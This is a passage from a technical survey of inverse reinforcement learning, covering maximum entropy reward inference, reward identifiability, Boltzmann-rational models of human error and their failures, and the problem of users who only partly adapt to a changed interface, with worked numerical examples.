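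The remedy is *regularisation*, which penalises large weights. Dudík and Schapire showed in 2006 that letting the model's counts differ from the observed ones by up to ε is equivalent to subtracting ε|θ| from the average log-likelihood. With ε at 0.05, the weight for the person who always picks A stops at log 19, or about 2.94, where the model predicts A 95% of the time. The other person's weight also falls, from 1.39 to log 3, or about 1.10. An ε of 0.3 or more would reduce it to zero, so ε should reflect how uncertain the observed averages are. According to the 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues, the bound on that uncertainty grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

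### From a route to a destination

Once the weights are known, an observer can use the same likelihoods to infer where someone is going. Ziebart and colleagues treat each taxi trip as a separate decision process that ends at its own destination, with one set of weights for all trips. The weights describe what drivers care about on the way, such as avoiding hard left turns. The observer can learn them from finished trips and apply them to a trip whose destination is unknown.

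Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each destination d after the driver has gone from x to y:

$$P(d \mid x \to y) \;\propto\; P(d)\,\exp\big(V_d(y) - V_d(x)\big)$$

V_d is the soft value of a place for someone heading to d. The cost of the stretch already driven is the same for every destination, so it cancels, leaving how much the stretch improved the driver's position for reaching each one.

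For example, the soft value at the start might be −10 for both a museum and a station (the values are negative because driving has a negative reward). A few blocks later, it is −9 for the museum and −11 for the station. The odds for the museum are then exp(1) to exp(−1), or about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. If three times as many trips end at the station as at the museum, the odds drop to 2.5 to 1, or 71%.

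Ziebart and colleagues tested this on trips that ended at one of five places around Pittsburgh, and took the prior probability of each place from the training trips. In one case the car was heading west, a very inefficient way to reach the three eastern destinations. The model divided nearly all the probability between the two western ones, mostly according to how often trips ended at each. The prior did not include the time of day, which would probably have helped to distinguish them.

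### Taxis and a simulated helicopter

The main taxi experiment tested how well the model could predict a driver's route given the start and destination. GPS receivers recorded more than 3,000 hours of driving by the 25 Pittsburgh drivers over 12 weeks. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the traces to a network of over 300,000 road segments and divided the traces into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They learned the weights from a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403.

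| Method | Route distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Boltzmann rule, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Boltzmann rule, cheapest route under its learned costs | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy model | 78.79% | 52.98% |

*Maximum margin planning* looks for costs that make the recorded routes better than every alternative by a clear margin. The fastest-route method learns nothing from the drivers and uses only expected speeds. The maximum entropy model beat it by 6.4 percentage points, but the Boltzmann rule, which also learns costs, beat it by 5.4. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the drivers' preferences, and only about one point came from the maximum entropy model of choice. Discarding the circular trips probably improved every method's results, since each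 method assumes that the driver is trying to get somewhere efficiently.

The 2010 paper tested the causal version on a simulated helicopter. Ziebart and colleagues took an optimal controller for hovering, added random noise to its commands and recorded five flights of 100 time steps each. They then inferred a cost function from these flights, once with maximum margin planning and once with the maximum causal entropy model. They computed the best controller for each inferred function and scored its flights on the true cost.

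Maximum margin planning did poorly, because no cost function has optimal flights whose features match those of the recorded ones. The controller from the causal model did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. The true cost was quadratic, so a policy that matches the average squares and products of the recorded states and commands has the same average cost as the demonstrator. In this setting, the model's policy adds random noise to the commands of the best controller for the inferred cost, and removing that noise can only lower the true cost.

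The helicopter was an easy case for the model, however, because the mistakes in its demonstrations were random noise around optimal commands. The taxi data came from real people, but the test measured whether the model could predict routes in the same city, not whether it had found the drivers' true preferences.

### What the demonstrations leave open

As with single choices, even unlimited data cannot separate the scale of the reward from β. The fitted weight is 1.39 for the person who picks A 80% of the time and 2.94, about twice as large, for someone who picks A 95% of the time. The second person may want A about twice as much as the first or may be more careful, and either would produce the same choices.

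*Potential shaping* is a subtler ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999 for perfect agents. It gives every state an arbitrary number Φ(s), called a potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The terms that shaping adds to the reward cancel along any path, except at its two ends. Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping also leaves the soft policy unchanged. Shaping lowers both the soft Q of every action in a state s and the state's soft value by Φ(s), and an action's probability depends only on the difference between its soft Q and the state's soft value.

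In the two-move example, the user gets 1 for arriving at B. If the potential is 0.5 in the cell next to B and 0 everywhere else, without discounting, the user gets 0.5 for moving into that cell, loses 0.5 for moving back out and gets another 0.5 for going on to B. The probabilities of pushing right are still 65.0% and then 73.1%, so an observer can't tell whether the user cares only about arriving or also enjoys getting closer.

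Shaping is harmless under any dynamics, provided the reward stays attached to where the cursor actually goes. Trouble starts when the observer attaches it to the push. Cao and colleagues show that all rewards of the form r(s, a) that fit an observed policy π can be written as

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where λ is the weight on entropy, or 1/β, and v can be any list of state values. The old dynamics P are part of this formula. An observer might record the shaped reward as "0.5 for pushing right in the first cell". If someone then reverses the mouse's directions, the observer still credits the user with 0.5 for pushing right, although that push now moves the cursor away from B.

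### Watching the same person in a second environment

A change in the dynamics can also help, because it separates explanations that were indistinguishable before. Suppose the right button on a screen opens page P, the left button opens page Q, and a user presses the right one 73% of the time. The user may prefer page P, or the right button may just be easier to reach. Let p be the extra value of page P and b the extra value of pressing the right button. If β is 1, the log odds of pressing the right button are b + p, which is about 1 at 73%.

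Next, the designer swaps the pages behind the buttons, and the logarithm of the odds becomes b − p. This gives a second equation, so the designer can solve for both b and p. If the user now presses the right button 27% of the time, the logarithm is −1, so b is 0, p is 1, and only the page matters. If the user presses it half the time, the logarithm is 0, so b and p are both 0.5.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Each of two environments gives a formula for the reward that contains its own unknown state values. Because the reward is the same in both, the formulas must agree for every state and action. On a grid of 100 cells with four moves, that gives 400 linear equations for 200 unknown values. If the environments differ enough, a condition they call *value-distinguishing*, the equations determine the reward up to a constant.

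This condition is hard to check as stated. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give an equivalent test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They put the equations' coefficients in a matrix and compute its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is one less than the number of unknowns. On the grid, the required rank is 199.

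The theorem also requires that:

- the reward for each state and action is the same in both environments;
- the person follows the soft-optimal policy in both;
- the observer knows λ, the discount factors, both sets of dynamics and the probability of every action in every state.

The second requirement includes the user knowing how the environment works. If the user never notices that the pages have swapped, they keep pressing the right button 73% of the time. The equations then give b = 1 and p = 0, and the observer concludes that the user prefers the right button and doesn't care about the pages.

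In practice, the observer also has to estimate the action probabilities and often the dynamics. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in these estimates can become large errors in the reward if the equations are close to redundant. Two environments that barely differ may therefore pass the rank test but still give a poor estimate of the reward.

Rolland and colleagues also found that if part of the state changes independently of everything the person does, as the weather does, no number of environments is enough to identify the full reward. A driver may dislike rain, but no route changes the weather, so this dislike never affects a choice. Limiting the reward to a few chosen features makes it easier to identify. When the reward remains ambiguous, Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which a reward that fits two environments still leads to optimal behaviour in a third.

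### Replacing the tables with neural networks

The fitting loop needs a table of all states, known dynamics and a complete planning calculation for every update of the weights. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how quickly this becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. A grid with N points for each of d variables has N^d states, so a robot arm with ten joints and 100 positions per joint would need 10²⁰ states.

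Neural networks can replace the tables, because the likelihood view of the problem allows the reward to be any differentiable function. Gleave and Toyer point out that the argument from matching feature counts no longer applies when the reward is a network, though the method still seems to work well.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel's *guided cost learning* (2016) avoids solving the planning problem exactly. It estimates the expected counts from paths sampled from an approximate policy, and corrects for the approximation by weighting each path by exp(reward) divided by the probability of sampling it. After each change to the reward, a few steps of reinforcement learning bring the sampling policy closer to the right one.

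Fu, Luo and Levine's *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, from 2018, turns the problem into a contest between two networks. One is a policy that imitates the person. The other, the discriminator, receives a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the person rather than from the policy:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. This is a reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, the same sum that the maximum causal entropy policy maximises. If training reaches its optimum, the policy copies the person, and f becomes the soft Q-value minus the soft value.

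The method extracts a reward from f by splitting f into a term for the current state and a shaping term. Gleave and Toyer prove that the state term equals the true reward up to a constant, but only if the true reward depends on the state alone, each action has a certain outcome, and the dynamics link the states closely enough. An ordinary grid with moves up, down, left and right fails the last condition. Its cells alternate between white and black like the squares of a chessboard, so an observer can raise the reward of all white cells and lower that of all black ones without changing any choice. The grid meets the condition if the person can also stay put.

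Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard test tasks meet the condition, and even if they do, training may not reach the best outcome. Good imitation is also weak evidence for a correct reward. They cite Kostrikov and colleagues, who found that a fixed reward for every step until a simulated one-legged robot falls over is enough to make it hop competently, although this reward contains nothing learned from a demonstration.

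### Recent uses

The largest published application, according to Rawat and Rust, is a route model for Google Maps that Barnes and colleagues described in 2024. It has 360 million parameters, was trained on 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

Rawat and Rust also compare inverse reinforcement learning with dynamic discrete choice models, which economists developed separately. Under a standard assumption about the random part of people's preferences, these models give the same exponential choice probabilities. Economists use them to predict the effects of untried policies. One team fitted such a model to car ownership in Denmark, where the tax on new cars is among the highest in the world, and used it to simulate lower rates. The equations are nearly the same, but economists assume that people choose optimally and that their choices look random because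 they respond to things the observer can't see. Much of the machine learning literature instead treats the randomness as error.

*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the reward is known and instead infers the rules that the demonstrator obeys. The method raises the penalty on whatever a reward-seeking policy does more often than the demonstrator. For example, a driver who never takes a fast shortcut may be avoiding it because it is forbidden. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also infers constraints from demonstrations, starting from the 2008 path model. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches feature counts from sampled behaviour to work out how fraudsters operate. *Maximum Entropy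 Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* fits the causal model to large simulated populations, including one of consumers choosing between products.

Psychologists have begun to use these methods to study how people differ. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, analysed 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. Standard adversarial inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people plan all the way to the end of the task. Kim and colleagues instead trained several policies that share one reward but look different distances ahead, and let the mixture depend on the situation. On road layouts and traffic scenarios held out from training, the share of actions predicted correctly rose from 54.9% to 64.7% for pedestrians and from 62.9%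 to 71.8% for drivers.

Kim and colleagues also derived two measures from how far ahead people looked. One correlated with self-reported anxiety and the other with motor impulsivity. They note that many combinations of a reward and a way of planning can produce the same behaviour. A reward inferred from human choices therefore depends on what the observer assumes about how people plan.

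## Do people err in the way the model assumes?

If a person picks A over B 80% of the time, the inferred difference in value is 1.39. That figure is right only if the person's errors follow the exponential curve. The fairest test of whether they do is in a fixed setting that the person knows well, since an unfamiliar system causes errors of its own.

### Four arguments for the exponential

The oldest argument starts from a consistency condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this condition, the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is on offer. Someone who picks tea twice as often as coffee should still do so when juice is added to the menu.

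Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows how the curve follows. Suppose that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values, d, and rise with it, and write ψ(d) for those odds. With three options, the odds of A against C must equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, so

$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2).$$

The only rising functions that turn sums into products in this way are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(βd). The argument depends on the third option, because any rising curve satisfies the condition when there are only two. Pitis points out that two options are the usual case when people compare answers from a language model.

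Luce was describing people, whereas Pitis offers the condition as a rule for how a designed agent should choose. Pitis adds a second condition to get from single choices to the soft values of the sequential model: how often the agent picks an option depends only on how much value it would lose if that option disappeared. For an option picked with probability p, the loss must then be −log(1 − p)/β. Pitis calls this second condition a strong assumption. It produces the model's bonus for having options, even if they are all alike.

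Discrete choice models in economics rest on random utility theory, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. They assume that people choose optimally but respond partly to things the observer can't see, such as their mood that day, which the observer treats as noise. The exponential rule follows if the noise is independent across options and comes from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Yellott proved in 1977 that, with three or more options and independent noise of one common shape, only the Gumbel satisfies Luce's condition.

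Moods need not follow a Gumbel distribution, though, and the choice of distribution matters most for big mistakes. If the noise were normally distributed with the same spread, a person would pick the better of two options that differ by 1 about 71% of the time, against 73% under the exponential rule with β at 1. If the options differ by 10, the exponential rule predicts a mistake about once in 22,000 choices, and the normal distribution about once in 57 million. An observer who sees one such mistake would therefore draw very different conclusions depending on which distribution they assume.

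Errors can also come from the effort of comparing options. Matějka and McKay assumed in 2015 that people pay for information in proportion to the *mutual information* between the options' true values and the choice, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The best policy for such a person is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, \exp(\beta\, Q(a)),$$

where π₀(a) is how often the person picks a across all situations of this kind. This is the plain exponential rule only if π₀ is the same for every option. Suppose a shopper has usually found better fruit on the left shelf and by default takes from it three times as often as from the right. On a day when both shelves are equally good, the odds are still 3 to 1, and an observer using the plain rule would infer a preference of log 3, or 1.10, that does not exist.

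Jeon and colleagues build their entropy argument on Herbert Simon's idea of *satisficing*, which means settling for an option that is good enough. The argument fixes only the person's average shortfall from the best reward. For two options that differ by 1 in reward, an average shortfall of 0.27 gives a β of 1.

A person who satisfices by taking the first acceptable item on a list behaves differently from what the exponential rule predicts. Their errors depend on the order of the list, and they never take an unacceptable item. The exponential rule ignores the order and gives every item some probability, including the unacceptable ones.

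Pitis regards the agreement between so many derivations as evidence that the exponential form is structurally important. This agreement is weaker evidence about people, because several of the derivations assume Luce's condition, which may be false. Pitis also describes a simple way to check the condition, which is to see whether the odds between two options change when others are added or removed.

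### Options that are nearly the same

Debreu objected to Luce's condition in 1960. In the standard version of his objection, a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Under Luce's condition, each of the three options gets a third, so the share of trips by car falls from a half to a third, although the commuter has gained only a choice of bus color. Pitis gives a version for language models in which ten of eleven equally good answers are paraphrases of each other, and the exponential rule gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability.

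Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested how people respond to near-duplicate options. They showed 80 online participants a grid with routes drawn around an obstacle, and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group could go left or take the mirror-image route on the right, and 47.5% went left. The other group saw two more routes on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the first. If the odds between the left route and each right-hand route stay the same, as Luce's condition requires, the share going left should drop to 23%. If people treat the three similar routes as one option, it should stay at 47.5%. In the experiment, 41% of this group went left.

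The 41% was significantly different from 23% but not from 47.5%. Only 37 people saw the larger set, so the 95% range around the 41% runs from roughly 25% to 56%. The result counts against the plain rule but leaves open how completely people merge similar routes. Participants also chose between finished drawings, while someone moving a cursor chooses one step at a time.

Bobu and colleagues propose a model, LESS, that divides the weight of each route by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

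$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp R(\xi)}{\int s(\xi, \xi')\, d\xi'}$$

R(ξ) is the reward of route ξ, and s measures how similar the features of two routes are. Each of three near-identical routes gets a third of its former weight, so together they count as one.

Crowding is normal in physical movement, because an arm can follow infinitely many slightly different paths. An observer using the plain rule learns too little from a demonstration in a crowded region, where many alternatives are about as good, and too much from one in a sparse region. In simulations, each model recovered the reward best when the simulated person followed that model, so the benefit of LESS depends on how closely real people follow it.

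Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm that carried a coffee mug. They didn't know these people's exact preferences, so they measured how much the inferred reward varied when they compared a demonstration with different random samples of alternative paths. When people had to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave steadier results than the plain rule with samples of up to 100 paths, and the two did equally well with 300 or more. When they pooled the demonstrations of all 12 people, the plain rule was steadier. These results don't show which model came closer to what the people wanted, because a steady estimate can still be wrong.

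McFadden's own remedy, from 1978, is the *nested logit* model, in which a person first chooses a group of similar options and then one member of the group. If a group has n equally good members, its odds grow by a factor of n^(μ/β), where β applies to choices within the group and μ to choices between groups. When μ equals β, the model reduces to the plain rule. As μ/β approaches 0, extra copies stop affecting the group's odds. The 41% in the route experiment corresponds to a ratio of about 0.26, though with so few participants a ratio of 0 also fits.

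These repairs require someone to specify which options are alike, as do the exponents that Mai and colleagues attach to each state. LESS takes this information from a list of features, so if people distinguish two routes by something that is not on the list, the model treats those routes as alike. The information-cost formula avoids the problem differently, provided that the copies split the default weight π₀ that a single option would have had.

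### Errors with a pattern

Near-duplicates distort the odds, but people who choose among them may still be aiming at what they want. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider people whose choices repeatedly depart from what they want in the same way. One cause is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so the person takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts for $3.44 and $100 in 30 days for $3.23, so a month ahead the same person prefers to wait for the $110. On day 30 they will change their mind and take the $100. The ordinary discount factor γ cannot produce this reversal, because each day of delay shrinks both rewards by the same proportion.

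In one of their examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the shop, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Her path therefore looks like random error under either goal. It makes sense if she prefers the café from a distance and did not foresee that the doughnuts would tempt her up close. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

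Evans and colleagues built a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and kind of discounting together. Given three trips on which someone ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, the model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. When the researchers showed the same trips to 50 people, 54% said the café was the favourite, which is within the margin of error of an even split.

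False beliefs can have a similar effect. If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such paths without telling them what the walker knew, and people mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The walkers in all these experiments were invented, so the results show how people interpret errors but not how often people make them.

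A model can account for systematic errors and still use the exponential rule. Evans and colleagues do this by changing the value inside the exponent to the one that a tempted or misinformed person would calculate. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) extends this approach to a general framework with separate terms for biased beliefs, mistaken ideas about the dynamics and the effort of processing information. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a special case of this framework. Each added term increases ambiguity because it provides another way to explain the same actions. For example, Alice may have given in to temptation, preferred the second doughnut shop, or not known that the first was open.

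A simpler approach is to keep the standard values and adjust β to account for the bias. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on simulated people, each with one of three biases, comparing a β fitted to each person with the default of 1. Fitting β improved the inferred rewards for short-sighted people and for people who attend mostly to the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimists, who overrate the chances of good outcomes. The best β for an optimist varied from one reward to another, so a β measured on one task did not carry over to the next. For very strong optimism, the exponential rule did not fit the behaviour well under any reward tested.

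The same issue affects human feedback on language models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* notes that a model with a fixed β treats every departure from the person's reward as uniform noise, even when a bias caused it, and proposes varying β to counter this.

### One β for everyone

People are also more careful in some tasks than in others. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to teach a computer five assigned rewards, each through five demonstrations and five comparisons between pairs of paths. They deliberately made the controls for the demonstrations slippery. For each reward, they estimated β from the person's responses for the other four. Using this estimate instead of the default β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

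The benefit was especially large when the computer could choose which kind of feedback to request. A simulation suggests why. The simulated person had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping the robot. A computer that assumed a β of 1 for all three chose less useful questions, because it underrated the comparisons.

Even if β is the same for every kind of feedback, demonstrations are more informative when it is high and comparisons are more informative when it is low. At low β, a person giving a demonstration picks almost at random from all possible paths and will usually pick one that reveals little, but a comparison offers only two paths, and the computer can choose both to be informative. Measuring β requires assigning people a goal, which weakens this approach because they may be more or less careful with goals of their own.

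Carefulness can also change within a single demonstration. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces β with a function β(s), so the model can describe a driver who is reliable on the motorway but erratic at roundabouts. The probability of a path then depends on the sum of β(s) × r(s) over its states. Only this product can be inferred from one person's behaviour, so a driver who is careless at roundabouts looks the same as one who doesn't mind what happens there. Lerner proposes comparing several people who share a goal but differ in skill. This method recovered the right values in a small simulated grid, but Lerner did not carry out the planned tests on human data.

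Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, instead give each feature i its own β:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here τ is a path, φ_i(τ) is the total of feature i along it and θ_i is how much the person cares about that feature. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. They may not care about the laptop (low θ), or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright (low β). The likelihood is the same in both cases, so more demonstrations of the same kind won't show which is true. The method is to find features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tell the person what they are and request new demonstrations with those features in mind.

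Merker and colleagues tested the asking step with 12 people and a real robot arm. After the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned behaviour by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. The learned behaviour got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without saying why, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. The differences were statistically significant but small. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether it can find that feature from real people's demonstrations.

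### Simulated users in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, compared models of people by how well they predict real actions and by how good an assistant one can train with them. Their task takes place in the building game Minecraft. The user sees the plan of a house, and the assistant has to infer it from what the user builds. Training the assistant requires a simulated user, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight:

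- Two pursue the reward directly. One of them uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a bonus for entropy, which approximates noisy rationality. The other uses AlphaZero, a planning algorithm that became known for playing chess and Go.
- Three imitate recordings of five people, who built houses in 18 sessions, half of them with a human helper.
- Three use a method called piKL, which combines such imitation with planning towards the reward.

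The table shows the two reward-based models and the versions of the other two model types that learned from all 18 sessions. Prediction loss is the average log-loss on real people's actions, so lower is better.

| Simulated user | Loss, person alone | Loss, person with helper | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with entropy bonus | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
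| Imitation | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

The PPO model predicted people extremely badly. The game has more than 20,000 possible actions, so guessing uniformly among them would give a loss of about 9.9, assuming the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning. Uniform guessing is the same as noisy rationality with β at 0, so the PPO model was far too confident for these people. This shows how much harm a poor approximation can do, but not that the exponential rule would fail with a well-chosen β.

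Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each simulated user and tested each assistant with all eight users. The assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero users performed worst, and those trained with the piKL users performed best. The imitation models predicted single actions slightly better than piKL did, but their small errors accumulated over a session, and they built much more slowly than real people. piKL resembles the information-cost formula, in which the choice depends on both a default policy π₀ and the value of each action. Giving more weight to planning made piKL build faster but predict less accurately.

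In a final study, 16 people built houses with an assistant trained with a piKL user. They needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. None tried an assistant trained with the PPO or AlphaZero users. The ranking of the eight is therefore based on simulated users, including some that predict people poorly.

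### Right predictions, wrong causes

A model can predict a person's choices accurately without identifying the reasons for them. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) reports this problem in data from two choice experiments. Some participants behaved exactly as structured models of limited rationality predict, but they also came within one or two deviations of maximising a utility. They could be following a rule that departs from maximisation, or they could be maximising with occasional mistakes. For most of the near-maximisers, random choice would be unlikely to produce so close a fit, but the paper offers little hope of a general answer to which explanation is right. It raises the question of what evidence other than choices could add.

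Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted people with a discount factor of 0.1. The exponential rule fitted their behaviour almost perfectly, and the best β hardly changed from one reward to another. The rewards inferred with this rule were still worse than those inferred by an observer who knew about the bias. People who barely look ahead act in much the same way whatever lies further off, so nearly every candidate reward fitted their behaviour equally well.

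Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes they could quit. Suppose such a person smokes on 95 days out of 100. With β = 1, the standard model infers that smoking is worth 2.94 more to them than not smoking, and it predicts tomorrow's choice well. A model of temptation can make the same prediction while inferring that the person would rather not smoke. The two models differ when the person can decide in advance, for example whether to keep cigarettes in the house next week. The standard model predicts that they will keep them, while the temptation model allows that they may throw them away.

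## What fails when the user partly adapts to the system?

The mistakes discussed so far occur in settings that people know well. With an unfamiliar system, people also make mistakes because they misjudge what the system will do, and these mistakes change whenever the system changes or they learn more about it. The maximum causal entropy model can fit such behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong goal.

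### Folding the interface into the dynamics

Let x be the user's command, such as a key press, a the machine's action, and g(a | s, x) the probability that interface g responds to x in state s with a. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, make the user's policy depend on the interface, which in this notation gives

$$p(x \mid s;\, g).$$

A user who fully understands the interface causes no trouble. All that matters to this user is where each command leads, and an observer can work that out by combining the interface with the machine's dynamics:

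$$P_g(s' \mid s, x) = \sum_{a} P(s' \mid s, a)\, g(a \mid s, x)$$

The observer then treats the commands as the actions and P_g as the dynamics, and runs the soft recursion as before. A reward that depends on where the cursor goes still applies to a new interface.

A user who ignores a change of interface is nearly as easy to model. They keep the policy that suited the old interface, g₀, so the observer can infer their goal using the old dynamics, P_g₀. The observer should then maximise the likelihood of the commands rather than match feature counts, because the two methods agree only if the recorded outcomes follow the dynamics that the user planned with. If someone secretly swaps the left and right keys, a user who wants the right-hand target mostly ends up at the left-hand one. Matching those arrivals under the old dynamics would suggest that the user prefers the left-hand target, while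 the key presses would still indicate a preference for the right-hand one.

*Partial adaptation* lies between these cases. For the same reward, the user's policy matches neither the model's prediction under the new dynamics nor its prediction under the old dynamics. Reddy and colleagues assume that people adapt partially to any interface.

The problem may not show up as a poor fit. Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that would produce a given policy works under any assumed dynamics, as long as every action has a positive probability. An observer who puts no limits on the reward can therefore always find one that reproduces the user's behaviour exactly.

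### Two swapped keys

Suppose the right key normally takes the cursor to a right-hand target and the left key to a left-hand one, and a designer swaps what the keys do. The user gets one press per trial. The right-hand target is worth 1 to them, the left-hand target is worth 0, and β is 2. They believe with probability q that the keys have been swapped.

The correct key is now the left one. The user expects it to lead to the right-hand target with probability q, so its expected reward is q, and that of the other key is 1 − q. The log odds of a correct press are therefore

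$$2\,\big(q - (1 - q)\big) = 2(2q - 1).$$

An observer who knows β can divide these log odds by 2 to find how much more the right-hand target is worth to the user. The answer depends on what the observer thinks the user knows.

| Belief in the swap (q) | Correct presses | Inferred value, if the observer assumes full understanding | Inferred value, if the observer assumes the user missed the swap |
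|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | −1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 27% | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 73% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 88% | 1 | −1 |

The true value is 1 in every row. An observer who assumes full understanding infers a reversed goal at q = 0, no goal at q = 0.5 and a goal at half strength at q = 0.75. An observer who assumes that the user missed the swap is right only at q = 0, so both are wrong for any user with q strictly between 0 and 1.

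The log odds depend on β, the belief q and the reward r for the right-hand target only through the product β(2q − 1)r. When q is above 0.5, a partly adapted user therefore looks like someone who is careless or who cares little about the target. When q is below 0.5, the log odds have the wrong sign, which no positive β can correct.

Even the milder error can change a decision. Suppose the program also has an upper target, which the user values at 0.7 and reaches with unswapped keys. With q at 0.75, the observer infers a value of 0.7 for the upper target and 0.5 for the right-hand one, and concludes that the user prefers the upper target.

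The error also shows up when the interface changes again. Suppose the designer undoes the swap while q stays at 0.75. The observer has inferred a goal of strength 0.5 and assumes the user understands the restored keys, so it predicts that 73% of presses will be correct. But the user still thinks the keys are probably swapped and presses the correct one only 27% of the time.

### Four things that can change

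Behaviour may shift with the interface because the user has a false belief, but the user's noise level, policy over time or goal can also change. In the table, all four users press the correct key 73% of the time while the keys are swapped, but their behaviour differs once the designer restores the keys.

| While the keys are swapped | After the designer restores them | Correct presses after that |
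|---|---|---|
| The user believes in the swap with probability 0.75 | The belief stays the same | 27% |
| The user knows about the swap, but β is only 1 on the strange layout | The user knows, and β returns to 2 | 88% |
| The user misses the swap for the first fifth of the session, then learns of it | The user doesn't notice the change back | 12% |
| The user knows about the swap, but the right-hand target is now worth only 0.5 to them | The user knows, and the target is still worth 0.5 | 73% |

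A user's *internal model* is what they believe about how the system responds. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe the example of an "illusion of control", in which people think outcomes are more predictable than they are. To model this illusion, they raise the true probabilities to a power n and rescale them. With n = 2, a push of the mouse that works 95% of the time seems to work 99.7% of the time.

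A user's internal model can also lack a command. A user who has never discovered a keyboard shortcut will not use it, and an observer who assumes they know it may conclude that they dislike what it does. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied observers who are wrong about which options a person considered. They found, according to Skalse and Abate, that this mistake can have a catastrophic effect on the inferred reward.

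If an awkward interface makes people less consistent, as Reddy and colleagues assume, their choices become noisier and β falls. A uniform change in β only rescales the inferred reward, so it causes little error within one interface. But an observer who compares interfaces may wrongly infer that the user wants the same target less on the awkward one. Merker and colleagues let β change after a robot tells people which feature they have neglected. They assume the same underlying reward before and after the robot's explanation, but give each set of demonstrations its own β for each feature. In the later demonstrations, β is high for the features the robot named and low for the rest.

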